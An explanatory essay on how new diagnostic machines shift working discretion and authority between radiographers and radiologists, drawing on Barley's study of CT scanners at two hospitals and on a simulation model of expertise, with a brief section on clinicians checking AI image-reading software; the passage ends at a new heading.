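# How new diagnostic technologies shift authority between technicians and clinicians

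## What do technicians and clinicians each contribute to a diagnosis?

A diagnostic technology is a machine or procedure that produces evidence of disease that nobody could get just by looking at and touching the patient. Such evidence includes X-ray pictures, ultrasound scans, stained slides of cells, and tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Hospitals usually split the work between technical staff, who operate the equipment or prepare and screen the specimens, and clinicians, who decide what the result means for the patient. Clinicians are people licensed to diagnose and treat, mostly physicians in what follows.

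Clinicians formally outrank technical staff, but a new machine sometimes weakens that ranking in practice, because the people who learn to run it come to know things that their superiors don't. The sociologist Stephen Barley watched this happen in the 1980s, when two Massachusetts hospitals acquired CT scanners, which use X-rays and a computer to build cross-sectional pictures of the body. The question has come up again with AI programs that interpret images, because a hospital can now delegate some of the reading as well as the picture-taking. Both cases are easier to understand if we first look at how the work was divided before them, which ordinary X-rays show best.

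### One chest X-ray

When a man of sixty sees his family doctor with a fever and a three-week cough, the doctor may suspect pneumonia and ask the local hospital for a chest X-ray. In Britain, *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* assign each duty in this process to a named role. The family doctor is the "referrer" and must supply the medical details that the hospital needs to judge the request. A "practitioner" then decides whether the exposure is justified, and an "operator" is responsible for each practical step that he or she carries out.

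The Society of Radiographers (2018), a British professional body, advises practitioners to weigh the purpose of the exposure for the particular patient, the likely benefit, the harm the radiation may do, the urgency, and whether another technique with less radiation or none would serve as well. The decision is easy for a feverish man with a three-week cough. It would be harder if his doctor had written only "unwell" on the request, or if he had already had the same image taken on Monday.

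The patient next sees a technologist, who is trained to produce medical images and is called a radiographer in Britain and much of Europe. The technologist stands the patient with his chest against the detector, rolls his shoulders forward to move the shoulder blades off the lungs, sets the exposure to suit his build, and tells him to breathe in and hold it. A shallow breath crowds the bases of the lungs and makes the heart look bigger than it is, and either effect can be mistaken for disease. If the patient is too weak to stand, the technologist has to find a way to get a usable image while he sits or lies down. The technologist then decides whether the images are technically acceptable or must be retaken, as a patient leaflet from the American Society of Radiologic Technologists (ASRT) explains. A repeat means a second dose of radiation, so the decision matters, though it is a small one.

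Technologists draw on *operating knowledge*, which is knowing how to make the machine produce a useful result. They may also have *working discretion*, which is the freedom to decide in practice how to do the examination. The two tend to go together, but a hospital could employ very skilled technologists and still have a doctor dictate every setting.

The picture then goes to a radiologist, a physician who specialises in medical images. The radiologist looks for anything abnormal, compares the picture with any earlier ones, and decides whether a pale patch low in the right lung is pneumonia, a tumour, an old scar or nothing. That takes *diagnostic knowledge*, an understanding of what the result reveals about disease. The radiologist writes and signs a report, perhaps recommending another X-ray in four to six weeks to check that the patch has gone. The signature carries both *formal authority*,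 the recognised right to issue the diagnosis, and liability if the diagnosis is wrong. The family doctor receives the report, considers it alongside the fever and the cough, and prescribes.

Technologists do not tell patients whether anything looks wrong on an image. They "are not qualified to read your x-rays", according to Lifespan's *Frequently Asked Questions About Radiology*, a page for patients of Rhode Island Hospital, and they check the images only to make sure the radiologist can interpret them. The profession's own rules in the United States draw the same line, giving technologists discretion in their work but no formal authority to diagnose. Under the American Registry of Radiologic Technologists' *Code of Ethics*, technologists exercise "care, discretion, and judgment" and take responsibility for their professional decisions, but recognise that interpretation and diagnosis are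 outside their scope of practice.

The authority to diagnose doesn't always match the ability to do it. A technologist who has seen thousands of chest X-rays over twenty years may well recognise a pneumonia before the radiologist has opened the file, but lacks the authority to act on that knowledge. A newly qualified doctor may have every right to act on an X-ray and be rather bad at reading one. Some British radiographers with postgraduate training now report X-rays officially, as Mitchell (2018) described in an article on a London hospital, so this authority can be extended to technologists.

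Many radiographers report using discretion that goes beyond operating equipment. Cornacchione, Zanardo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,548 radiographers, most of them in Europe, for *The evolution of radiographers*. Of these, 86 percent said they were responsible for optimising image quality, and 66 percent agreed that they work independently of radiologists and the other physicians in their field. Sixty-four percent said they are the only health professional in direct contact with the patient during the examination, and 81 percent said they can spot clinical problems in a request and raise them with the doctor who sent it.

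These figures may not represent all radiographers, because respondents volunteered, nearly half of them worked in the United Kingdom, and the questionnaire was only in English. The survey also included people who work with CT, MRI and radiotherapy, so the figures aren't specific to plain X-rays. Most importantly, the figures reflect radiographers' views of their own independence, which radiologists might rate lower. Still, only a very large bias could produce these figures if radiographers merely followed orders.

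### Why the arrangement lasted

Technicians and clinicians differ in knowledge and rank but have to cooperate on every image. With X-ray, they seem to have had fairly little friction over how to take the picture. In *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation*, Black, Carlile and Repenning (2004) suggest this was because the expertise needed to operate the machine and the expertise needed to interpret the image were clearly defined and separable, which was no longer true for CT. They make the point in passing, to contrast X-ray with CT, and do not test it, but it fits how the work is done.

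Standard views made it possible to separate taking an X-ray from interpreting it. "Chest, from back to front" refers to a fixed procedure that specifies where the patient stands, where the tube points and when to make the exposure. A technologist can follow this procedure and then check the picture using marks unrelated to disease. Both lung tips should be in the frame, the inner ends of the collarbones should be equally far from the spine (if not, the patient was twisted), and enough ribs should be visible above the diaphragm to show that the patient took a proper breath. These checks work the same way whether the lungs are healthy or full of tumour, so a technologist can make a very good picture without being able to interpret it.

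The same recipe also helped radiologists, because it made every chest picture come out in roughly the same form. A radiologist in another room or another town could compare a new picture with last year's without worrying much about who had taken it. Most failures of technique were also visible in the picture. If it was blurred or twisted, the radiologist could send it back without knowing exactly how to fix it. Radiologists could therefore supervise technologists' work by looking at the results, and didn't need to be able to do the work themselves.

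The separation was never total. Technologists need to know a lot of anatomy to position a patient, and must understand a request well enough to notice when a doctor has asked for the wrong knee. Radiologists learn some physics. But each side could rely on the other's work through a product both understood, and neither had to ask the other for help with the core of the job. Having to ask causes trouble when the person asking is supposed to be the superior.

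### Rank and territory

Separable knowledge explains why the two jobs could stay apart, but not why one ranks so far above the other. The American sociologist Eliot Freidson gave the classic answer in *Medical Personnel*, an encyclopedia entry from the 1960s that describes a set of occupations under the ultimate control of physicians. Physicians discover or approve much of what these workers learn; the work assists diagnosis and treatment without replacing them; it usually starts with a doctor's order; and the public gives it less prestige. The position of these occupations depends on their relation to medicine rather than on the tasks themselves. A herbalist may do some of the same things as a pharmacist, but people call the herbalist a quack because he works outside medical authority. An occupation can escape physicians' control to the extent that it has what Freidson calls "functional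 autonomy", the ability to work without medical supervision and to attract its own patients without referrals. A technologist may work alone in a room all day and still be unable to attract patients independently, since every patient arrives on someone else's request. *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession* points out that, on Freidson's account, control over one's own work is not enough for dominance, because many occupations have it without having much power. Freidson did not think the hierarchy was fixed. He already saw the American pyramid, with the physician alone at the top, flattening into a plateau that physicians shared with newer professions such as clinical psychology.

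In *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, a paper first published in 1986, Andrew Abbott, another American sociologist, complained that earlier studies had dwelt on how professions organise themselves and ignored the work and who controls it. He argued that professions compete for work, and that this competition is "the determining fact in the history of professions". They compete for *jurisdiction*, an occupation's recognised claim to a particular kind of task. Abbott's cases in that paper were the American and English legal professions, so applying the idea to a radiology department is an extension, though a natural one. Reading X-rays is a jurisdiction, and radiologists have had to defend it. A new machine also creates tasks that belong to nobody yet, such as choosing how thick a CT slice should be. Freidson's account suggests that physicians will get whatever they want of the new work, while Abbott's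 leaves more room for them to lose some of it, particularly if they aren't around when people settle who does what.

### Checking an answer and checking a machine

Whoever holds formal authority has to check others' work. With the chest X-ray, that meant checking the technologist's image. When an AI system supplies part of the interpretation, the clinician must also check the system's reading, and can do so in two very different ways.

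A *case check* means judging whether an AI output is right for one patient. Suppose software marks a small round spot on the man's X-ray as a possible tumour. The radiologist sees a matching spot at the same height on the other side, recognises both as nipples, and dismisses the mark. The check takes a few seconds and draws on diagnostic knowledge and the image.

A *system audit* measures how the AI system performs over many patients, including changes over time and differences between groups. For example, a hospital could gather a year of chest X-rays, find out which patients turned out to have lung cancer, and count how many of those cancers the software had missed before and after its latest update, in men and in women, and on the old and new X-ray machines. This work isn't urgent, and much of it is record-keeping and statistics. The general idea is older than AI. Britain's 2017 regulations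 on medical radiation define "clinical audit", a systematic review of a department's radiological practice.

Measuring software's accuracy across many patients and judging its result for one patient are separate tasks, and neither can replace the other. Suppose the software misses 10 percent of lung cancers, and 20 percent after an update. A radiologist whose patients include twenty such cancers a year should expect two misses before the update and four after it. But even without the update, four or more misses would occur by chance in about one year in eight, so a radiologist who heard about every miss still could not tell from personal experience that the miss rate had doubled. An audit of 1,000 cancers would show misses rising from about 100 to about 200, too large an increase to attribute to chance. An audit that finds the software excellent on average, however, gives the radiologist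 no reason to trust it when it marks a nipple shadow as a possible cancer.

Both kinds of checking need people who are able and willing to disagree with the machine. Three terms describe how this can fail. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill, which *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) calls "regression through disuse". *Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during training. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead one to reject it.

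Old and new diagnostic machines raise the same question of whether people can supervise a machine they no longer work with closely. Radiologists could leave the X-ray apparatus to others because they still read the images every day, and bad technique was visible in them. CT was harder to supervise from a distance. According to Black and colleagues, people learn to operate a scanner by making the decisions about scans, so doctors who stayed away from it limited what they could learn. AI that interprets images makes supervision harder still, because clinicians hand over the work that builds the knowledge they need to check it. According to NHS guidance, AI in Britain may legally support human decisions but not replace them. Formal authority therefore stays with a person for now, whether or not that person still reads enough images unaided to notice when the software is wrong.

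## What happened when CT scanners arrived in two hospitals?

X-ray work ran on standard views, which a technologist could produce without knowing how to read them. CT had few standard procedures at first. Black and colleagues point out that at both of the hospitals Barley studied, radiologists kept revising their ideas of how to scan as they saw the images. If a scan shows a dark patch at the edge of the liver, for example, someone has to decide whether to take extra, thinner slices through it. That decision is about running the machine, but it is easier to make with some idea of what the patch might be. A technologist who learned to scan well was therefore likely to pick up some diagnostic knowledge, and a radiologist who wanted useful pictures had a reason to care about the controls.

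### How Barley studied the two departments

Barley did the fieldwork for his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and reported it in a thesis of nearly 500 pages, *The professional, the semi-professional, and the machines* (1984). The best-known version is a 1986 article, *Technology as an occasion for structuring*. Johnson, Langley and colleagues (2007) reprinted the article in a book on business strategy, partly because they admired its design and style, although Barley didn't present it as a study of strategy. Black and colleagues summarised the article at length in 2004, and the staffing, phases and quotations for both hospitals come from their summary.

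The hospitals, which Barley called Suburban and Urban, had identical scanners. He began observing radiologists and technologists at work before CT was in use, which gave him a baseline, and continued for nearly nine months afterwards. Radiologists and technologists had little need to talk to each other about a standard X-ray, so if people in the same jobs began to consult or quarrel over CT, Barley had some grounds for linking the change to the new machine.

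Barley observed months of conversation, far too much to compare directly, so he reduced it to *scripts*, the outlines of exchanges that kept recurring. Suppose a technologist mentions that she started the scan a little higher because the patient is tall, and the radiologist says that's fine. The next day, another technologist explains why he repeated a slice, and the radiologist nods. The details differ, but in both exchanges a technologist justifies a choice that nobody had questioned and a doctor approves it. Barley called this script "unsought validation".

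Scripts let Barley compare one hospital with another, and the same hospital at different times. If technologists stop justifying themselves to doctors and doctors start asking technologists for help, the roles have changed, even if the job titles and organisation chart have not. The weakness of the method is that somebody has to judge which exchanges count as the same, and a different observer might sort them differently. Barley also counted who made decisions. In a later article on his fieldwork, *Images of Imaging* (1990), he argued that close observation and numerical analysis are compatible.

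### Suburban: teaching the boss

Suburban opened its CT unit with one radiologist, who had used CT before, and four technologists. The hospital had hired two of the technologists for their CT experience and moved the other two, who had none, from elsewhere in the radiology department.

For the first three weeks the arrangement worked rather well. Technologists explained what they had done and the radiologist confirmed it. They asked him practical questions about operating the scanner. He told them how he liked a scan done and often explained why, for example that a certain procedure would show a sign of disease more clearly. These explanations grew into long conversations about disease and interpretation, which were unusual in the other imaging areas. As the technologists showed their competence, he left more to them, and Barley thought the unit was coming close to the ideal of "complementary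 professions working in concert". Three weeks with a single radiologist is weak evidence for any general claim, and he may simply have been a good teacher.

In the fourth week, five radiologists who had never worked with CT began rotating through the unit, so only one in six radiologists there had experience with it. (Black and colleagues date the change to day 21.) The technologists now knew more about the scanner than most of the doctors supervising them. From the previous three weeks of conversation, they had also learned some things about reading its images that the newcomers did not know.

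This put the technologists in an awkward position when a new radiologist asked an irrelevant question or suggested something that wouldn't work. Correcting a superior openly would have been an affront, but keeping quiet might have led to a useless scan. They settled on what Barley called *clandestine teaching*, supplying the right information without appearing to teach. If a radiologist didn't know the usual slice thickness, for example, a technologist might ask whether to use thinner slices "as usual".

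Sometimes the radiologists' questions went beyond the controls. In a *role reversal*, a radiologist asked a technologist what an image showed about disease, and the technologist offered an interpretation. Normally radiologists taught technologists about pathology, if anyone did. At least one technologist did not enjoy the reversal. "It's not my job to tell them how to do their job", this technologist told Barley, who noted that the remark came out nervously.

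The third new script was *blaming the technologist*, in which radiologists held technologists responsible for problems with the equipment. Barley thought the radiologists were hostile because they weren't used to looking ignorant, were afraid of making a serious mistake, and were baffled by the computer. The technologists came to think that the radiologists knew less than they should.

Both sides found ways to avoid these encounters. The technologists began making routine decisions without asking, and the radiologists retreated to their office, where they saw the scans only once they were complete. Barley named this phase "usurping autonomy", though the radiologists also gave up their place at the scanner to save face. Black and colleagues add that the technologists were now scanning without much insight into how their images informed a diagnosis.

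### Urban: orders without reasons

At Urban, by contrast, the radiologists began with more experience than the technologists. Black and colleagues count both of its first CT radiologists as experienced, though one was recruited from outside and the other was already on the staff and had kept up with the research literature on body scanning. Reading that literature was much less preparation than using a scanner, but it was more than the eight technologists had. They were skilled in X-ray and other kinds of imaging, but none had ever operated a CT body scanner.

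The radiologists took charge. They gave directions, usually without saying why, and sometimes then contradicted them (Barley called these contradictions *countermands*). They also took over the machine's controls (*usurping the controls*). The technologists responded by prompting the radiologists to tell them what to do next (*direction seeking*).

Barley's explanation is that this persisted because each side was reacting sensibly to the other, though the result suited neither. The technologists kept asking partly because they didn't know what to do, but also because the orders seemed arbitrary to them. If a radiologist might say one thing today and the opposite tomorrow, there was no rule to learn, and it was safest to ask every time. The radiologists took the constant questions as a sign that the technologists weren't trying to learn, so they tightened their control. That gave the technologists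 even less opportunity to work things out for themselves.

After four weeks the radiologists tried to break the pattern by staying out of the scanning area, hoping that the technologists would become independent if left alone. The plan failed because the technologists had found no method in the directions they had been getting. Rather than experiment, they often interrupted the radiologists in their office. This made the radiologists more aware than ever of how dependent the technologists were, even in routine matters. The radiologists grew irritated and answered with derision, unexpected criticism and accusing questions. At the end of the sixth week they went back to the scanner, and the earlier scripts resumed.

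Barley called these two phases "constructing and ensuring ineptitude", attributing the technologists' helplessness at least partly to how the radiologists treated them. Some of the eight may have been poorly suited to the work, as the radiologists believed. But the technologists were already skilled in other kinds of imaging, so a lack of ability was probably not the only cause.

The pattern lasted about fifteen weeks. On day 105 in Black and colleagues' chronology, the hospital transferred out the four technologists whom the radiologists considered least competent. At the same time, radiologists new to CT began rotating through the unit, and the two original radiologists resumed duties elsewhere in the department. Two of the six radiologists now had CT experience when they arrived, while the four remaining technologists had months of it.

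At Suburban, a very similar influx of newcomers had led to embarrassment and withdrawal. At Urban, the new radiologists stayed in the room and asked the technologists for directions, a script that Barley called *technical consultation*. In another script, *mutual execution*, radiologists and technologists asked each other for directions and got them.

Technical consultation and role reversal can look alike because in both, a doctor asks a technologist for help. In technical consultation, a radiologist asks about operating the machine, for example "How do I get thinner slices here?" That is the technologist's recognised job, so the radiologist can ask without losing much dignity. In role reversal, the radiologist asks about something that is the radiologist's own job, such as "Is that a tumour?"

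Urban changed two things at once, so Barley's observations can't separate their effects. The newcomers' willingness to ask questions may have made the difference, or the unit may have worked better because the four weakest technologists had left. Time may also have helped, since after fifteen weeks the technologists who stayed had seen many scans, though mostly while watching a doctor.

### Who made the decisions

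Barley sorted conversations into scripts. He also calculated what percentage of operating decisions the radiologists made, and plotted it over time for each hospital. An operating decision is a choice about how to carry out the scan, such as where to begin or how thick to make the slices. The percentage is a fairly direct measure of working discretion.

At Suburban, radiologists made most of the decisions at first, and technologists took over a significant part after the inexperienced doctors arrived. At Urban, radiologists made a high percentage of the decisions for the first fifteen weeks and carried out many scans themselves. Technologists there made an appreciable share only after the staff changed, and doctors still stayed to guide the work. Black and colleagues describe Barley's graphs only in these general terms and give no percentages.

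Barley concluded that scanning decisions became more "decentralised" at Suburban, where doctors gave them up to technologists, and stayed more "centralised" at Urban. Hunter (2010) reanalysed Barley's data in *Same technology, different outcome?* and disputed that the two hospitals had decentralised at different rates. On either reading, technologists at both hospitals ended with more discretion than they had in the first weeks, and the largest change at each hospital followed the arrival of doctors who were unfamiliar with the scanner.

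The scripts also capture much that a percentage leaves out. Suppose technologists make 60 percent of the decisions in each of two departments. In one, the radiologist stands beside them and says what she hopes to see, so they learn what the images are for and she learns what the machine can do. In the other, the radiologist is down the corridor with the door shut, and he and the technologists learn little from each other.

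### What the radiologists kept

The technologists at Suburban gained a lot of discretion in their work, while those at Urban gained less, and gained it later. The Suburban technologists also gained some diagnostic knowledge from the first radiologist and from the scans themselves. Technologists did not gain formal authority to diagnose at either hospital. Even after the retreat at Suburban, when technologists had the most freedom, they ran the machines and radiologists produced the diagnoses. The jobs had become more specialised than they were during the first three weeks.

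Rank still mattered in other ways. Radiologists could choose whether to be in the scanning room and who would perform a scan. When they found the exchanges at Suburban humiliating, they could leave, but a technologist who disliked being blamed for a faulty machine still had to scan the next patient. At Urban, the four technologists who lost their places in the unit were those the radiologists thought poorly of. Suburban's technologists thought their radiologists knew too little, but this had no comparable consequence, except that the radiologists could probably sense it.

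The technologists also could not gain an official qualification for what they knew about images, because certification programmes for CT technologists did not yet exist.

Retellings of the study often blur its findings. The podcast Talking About Organizations claims in its summary that Suburban's technologists usurped the radiologists' superior position until they were "practically doing the diagnosis". Barley made the more limited claim that radiologists sometimes asked technologists what a scan showed, and technologists sometimes answered. The summary also describes a similar result at Urban, with the radiologists finally yielding to the technologists' knowledge of the equipment, although Barley emphasised how much of their traditional authority Urban's doctors retained. AcaWiki's short entry on the article, *Technology as an occasion for structuring*, comes closer to Barley's account,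 describing one department where radiologists and technologists ended up working side by side and another where they drew apart.

The role reversals embarrassed radiologists, but they could also affect diagnoses. If a radiologist asks whether a bright spot is blood and a technologist replies that the scanner often produces spots like that, the answer may well change the report. The radiologist still signs it, but part of the judgement is the technologist's. Black and colleagues give no count of role reversals, and their summary doesn't indicate how often one altered a diagnosis. A handful of incidents could have driven the radiologists out of the room without affecting many patients.

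### From tasks to networks

Barley's 1986 article showed that the same scanner could accompany different arrangements in different hospitals. In *The alignment of technology and structure through roles and networks* (1990), Barley compared old and new machines and asked how a machine could affect an organisation's structure at all. Drawing on the social theorist S. F. Nadel, he argued that the effects travel upwards in a definite order.

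A machine's physical properties first change what Barley called the "nonrelational" elements of a role, roughly those that can be described without mentioning anyone else, such as tasks and skills. These changes then affect the "relational" elements, or how the person deals with people in other roles. Changes in these dealings eventually alter the organisation's social networks, the wider pattern of who deals with whom. For example, a CT technologist might first learn to run a computer and recognise a usable cross-section. Doctors would then start coming to her with questions, and after enough of these, the CT staff would have a different place in the department from the technologists who still take chest X-rays.

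Barley illustrated the theory with his observations of traditional and computerised imaging devices in two radiology departments and with sociometric data, which record the ties between people. Comparing devices within a department usefully complements comparing hospitals. If people behave differently around the CT scanner and the X-ray machine in the same building, the hospital's general culture can't be the whole explanation. The difference could still be due to different sorts of people working on the two machines, or to CT being new, in which case it would have faded in time.

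On this theory, even an expensive new machine should leave the hierarchy intact unless it changes people's skills. An X-ray tube that did the same job a little faster, for example, would require no new skills and so should not change relations among staff. The idea is plausible, but events at Urban suggest that relations also affect skills. Radiologists there habitually took over the controls, which helped determine who became skilled with the scanner.

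### Two hospitals and one observer

The study's most serious limit is that it covers only two hospitals, which differed in several ways from the first day. Suburban had four technologists and Urban had eight. Suburban had brought in technologists who knew CT, while Urban had retrained its own. At the start, Suburban's unit had one radiologist, whose preferences the technologists could learn, and Urban's had two, who may not always have wanted the same thing. Any of these differences, or the personalities involved, could have contributed to what followed, and two cases are too few to estimate how much each one mattered.

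Barley was also a single observer, and the people he followed knew he was there. His presence might have made a radiologist more polite than usual, or more anxious about looking foolish. Added anxiety would be the more serious problem, because fear of looking foolish is central to Barley's explanation of events at Suburban. But his presence is unlikely to have created the whole pattern, since he observed both hospitals and the newcomers withdrew only at Suburban.

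As Black and colleagues note, Barley's data don't cover how members of the same occupation dealt with one another. For instance, Suburban's two experienced technologists may have trained their two inexperienced colleagues, whereas Urban's eight technologists had no experienced colleague to learn from. Such training would help explain why Suburban's unit got going so quickly.

Barley also did not collect data on the quality of the diagnoses. The tension at Suburban may have harmed patients, if radiologists in their office missed things they would have caught by talking to the technologist. It's also possible that the technologists' scans were excellent and the radiologists read them well. To find out, someone would have needed to compare the reports from each phase with what later turned out to be wrong with the patients.

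The observations ended after 37 weeks, while Suburban's second phase was still under way. By then the newcomers had been rotating through CT for about eight months, and Barley's study does not show whether they went back into the scanning room once they were familiar with the machine.

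## Why did the same scanner shift control in one hospital more than in the other?

When radiologists new to CT arrived, those at Suburban retreated to their office, while those at Urban stayed at the scanner and asked for help. Barley suspected that the difference came from how expertise was distributed between radiologists and technicians, but he didn't say which kind of expertise mattered or how it led to one arrangement rather than the other. Black and colleagues tried to answer both questions by turning his observations into equations and simulating the two hospitals on a computer.

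One explanation is that people learn to run a scanner by running it, and those who know more than their colleagues get to run it more often. A modest lead in the first week can then become a large one by the ninth month without anybody planning it.

### Learning by doing

Black and colleagues treat each occupation as a single pool of operating knowledge, measured as the fraction of scanning procedures that its members can carry out. Call the doctors' knowledge D and the technologists' knowledge T, each between 0 and 1. Each pool starts at some level and changes with what the group learns:

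T(t) = T(0) + ∫₀ᵗ (technologists' learning rate) ds

D(t) = D(0) + ∫₀ᵗ (doctors' learning rate) ds

The integral adds up everything the group has learned since the first day, so T stays the same on any day the technologists learn nothing.

How fast each group learns depends on who makes the decisions, and the model has three rules for that. Technologists carry out every procedure they know, even if the doctors know it too. Doctors carry out the procedures that only they know. The two groups divide up the procedures that nobody knows yet according to their relative knowledge, r = D/T. The doctors' share of these new procedures is

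N = rᵃ / (1 + rᵃ)

The exponent *a* measures how strongly the doctors, who assign the work, favour the more skilled group. If *a* is 1, the work is split in proportion to knowledge, so doctors who know five times as much as the technologists take 83 percent of the new procedures. Black and colleagues set *a* at 2, which they consider a mild bias towards the more skilled group. That description is generous, since the same doctors then take 96 percent.

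Putting the three rules together gives each group's share of all the operating decisions:

Technologists' share = T + (1 − N)(1 − D)(1 − T)

Doctors' share = D(1 − T) + N(1 − D)(1 − T)

The term (1 − D)(1 − T) is the fraction of procedures that nobody knows, assuming that the two groups' knowledge overlaps only by chance. The shares always add up to 1. They then determine how fast each group learns:

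Technologists' learning rate = (technologists' share − T) / τ

Doctors' learning rate = (doctors' share − D) / τ

τ, measured in days, sets the general pace of learning. A group learns fastest when it is making many more decisions than it has the skill for, and it slows down as its skill catches up.

Black and colleagues guessed the starting values from Barley's description. They set the doctors' knowledge at 0.5 in both hospitals. They set the Suburban technologists' knowledge at 0.3, reasoning that the two experienced ones might know 60 percent of the procedures and the other two knew none. They set the knowledge of Urban's eight technologists at 0.1 to account for whatever carried over from other kinds of imaging.

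Suppose there are 100 procedures. Suburban's technologists know 30 and carry those out. The doctors know half of the remaining 70, so they do 35, and nobody knows the other 35. With r at 1.67, the doctors take about 74 percent of these, or 26, and the technologists take the other 9. The technologists therefore make about 39 percent of the decisions on the first day.

Urban's technologists know only 10 of the 100 procedures. The doctors know 45 of the other 90, and nobody knows the remaining 45. Because the doctors now know five times as much as the technologists, they make the decisions on 43 of those 45. The technologists decide the other two and the 10 they know, or about 12 percent of the total.

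(These figures depend on applying the exponent to r alone in the bottom half of the formula for N. Applying it to the whole of 1 + r would give 51 and 24 percent. But then Suburban's doctors would get fewer than half of the new procedures despite knowing more, which contradicts Black and colleagues' own account of what a value above 1 means.)

The difference in learning is even larger than the difference in decisions. In the model, technologists learn only from the unfamiliar procedures they get to try. Suburban's technologists try 9 and Urban's fewer than 2, so Suburban's start out learning about five times as fast. Urban's doctors quickly learn the unfamiliar procedures and take them over, which leaves the technologists even less to practise on. In the simulation, Urban's technologists hardly improve, while Suburban's come to dominate the scanning.

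This fits the early weeks at both hospitals, but the model's rules are crude. Its technologists never learn a procedure by watching a doctor or hearing one explain it, although Suburban's first radiologist spent three weeks explaining things. The model also assumes that doctors step aside whenever a technologist knows the procedure, which is rather generous to doctors, as Black and colleagues partly concede. They inferred this rule from the periods when the two groups got on well, and Urban's first radiologists were probably less considerate. But a harsher rule would have left Urban's technologists even further behind, so this simplification doesn't undermine the result.

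### How embarrassment stops learning

Black and colleagues added a second pair of pools, for diagnostic knowledge, because operating knowledge alone can't explain why Suburban's new radiologists left the room. A radiologist who didn't know how thick to make the slices could have let the technologist decide and stayed to watch.

Doctors start with some ability to interpret CT scans, because medical training teaches them things about disease that apply to any kind of image. Technologists can develop this ability only up to a point, because no amount of time at the scanner is likely to replace that training. Within these limits, both groups can learn what disease looks like on CT, but only while doctors are taking part in the scanning.

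In the model, doctors leave because of the *threat of role reversal*, which is the fraction of diagnostic knowledge that technologists have and doctors lack. For example, a technologist may know that bright streaks beside a metal hip come from the metal, not from disease, while a radiologist new to CT may not. The more technologists know that radiologists don't, the greater the risk that a radiologist will have to ask them. Black and colleagues assume that doctors react strongly, so that a few role reversals greatly reduce the time they spend in the room. Their charts plot the threat only up to about 5 percent.

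Doctors who stay learn to read CT scans, which reduces the threat and gives them less reason to leave. If they leave, they stop learning, so next week they have the same reason to stay away. Technologists' learning about diagnosis limits itself, because the more they learn, the more likely the doctors are to leave, and then nobody is there to teach them. They can keep getting better at running the machine while learning little about which pictures would help with a diagnosis.

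Black and colleagues simulated Suburban by lowering the doctors' knowledge in the model on day 21, when the inexperienced radiologists arrived. The new doctors immediately leave more decisions to the technologists. They also begin to learn how to read CT scans, but the technologists have already had three weeks of informal teaching from the first radiologist, so the threat of role reversal is high. The doctors withdraw, and both groups learn more slowly. In a comparison run without the newcomers, the early cooperation continues.

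For Urban, they made a similar cut on day 105 and slightly raised the technologists' operating knowledge to reflect the four transfers. The remaining technologists had spent fifteen weeks taking orders without being given reasons and had picked up very little diagnostic knowledge. The new doctors could ask them about the controls with little risk of having to ask them about disease, so the doctors stayed in the room and both groups learned.

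If the model is right, the bad treatment of Urban's technologists perversely made it easier for the next group of doctors to work with them, because it kept them too ignorant to be a threat. Suburban's first radiologist taught his technologists well, which made it harder for his colleagues to work with them. The model implies that the newcomers at Suburban were the ones who needed teaching, before they met the technologists.

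However, the simulations can't separate the effect of Urban's new doctors from that of the transfers, because the published runs compare the whole staffing change with no change.

### Why technologists never came to dominate

Black and colleagues replace Barley's single scale from centralised to decentralised with three patterns that also take account of who is in the room and who is learning.

In *collaboration*, doctors and technologists work at the scanner together and both gain knowledge of CT. This happened at Suburban in the first three weeks and at Urban after day 105. In *professional dominance*, doctors make most of the decisions and do most of the learning, as at Urban for the first fifteen weeks. In *occupational separation*, technologists run the scanner, doctors read the finished images elsewhere, and neither group learns much from the other. Suburban followed this pattern from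 the fourth week on.

Neither hospital showed a fourth possible pattern, in which technologists dominate doctors. Black and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' authority over diagnosis. When Urban's doctors were more skilled with the scanner, they could take the controls away from the technologists. When Suburban's technologists were more skilled, they could not take over the reports, and the doctors could leave with their authority intact. That authority rests on medical school, years of hospital training and official credentials, and it changes so much more slowly than skill with a new scanner that it can be treated as fixed over nine months.

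The explanation is plausible, but the simulations provide no independent support for it. In the equations, doctors can allocate the work and leave the room, and there is a cap on what technologists can learn about diagnosis, so technologist dominance was unlikely to appear. The only real evidence is that Barley didn't see such dominance in two hospitals. That evidence also depends on how dominance is defined, because Suburban's technologists came fairly close if controlling the scanner is enough.

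### What balanced expertise is supposed to achieve

Black and colleagues also tried starting conditions that neither hospital had. They scored each simulated hospital after 260 days by its *total practical knowledge*, which is the sum of the technologists' operating knowledge and the doctors' diagnostic knowledge, as a percentage of the most the two groups could have. In the table below, the brackets show starting operating knowledge first, then starting diagnostic knowledge.

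| | Technologists low (10%, 0%) | Technologists medium (50%, 18%) | Technologists high (90%, 35%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctors low (10%, 20%)** | 99% | 55% | 75% |
| **Doctors medium (50%, 60%)** | 56% | 98% | 85% |
| **Doctors high (90%, 90%)** | 55% | 81% | 96% |

The three hospitals that start with both groups at the same level finish between 96 and 99 percent, and the six unbalanced ones finish between 55 and 85 percent. Black and colleagues conclude that relative expertise matters more than absolute expertise, and that adding knowledge to only one side can leave a hospital worse off. For instance, a hospital with beginners on both sides finishes at 99 percent, but replacing its doctors with experts lowers that to 55 percent. For hospitals that can't afford to hire a balanced staff, they suggest training the group that is behind.

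Despite that 55 percent score, the patients could be getting excellent scans. If the two halves of the score count equally, doctors who can interpret everything and technologists who can carry out only a tenth of the procedures would together score exactly 55. The doctors in this hospital started out able to perform 90 percent of the procedures themselves, which the score doesn't count. The hospital would be using expensive radiologists to do a technologist's job, and it would have a problem when they were away, but its staff would know how to use the machine.

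The table also puts two groups of beginners three points above two groups of experts after nine months, but I doubt any hospital manager would act on a gap that small. The percentages are more useful for roughly separating balanced from unbalanced starts than for forecasting.

*Collaborating across boundaries* (Black, 2002), a doctoral dissertation containing an earlier form of the analysis, also recommends using staffing and training to balance expertise. Its hospital case draws on the same ethnography, so it isn't independent confirmation. Black and colleagues also cite research from outside radiology on less-invasive surgery, in which surgeons depend more than before on information from nurses and technicians. Hospitals had the most success with this surgery when whole teams went through extensive simulated training together. This gives some support for training the occupations jointly,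 but it doesn't show that the training worked because it equalized their knowledge.

### A model that already knew the answer

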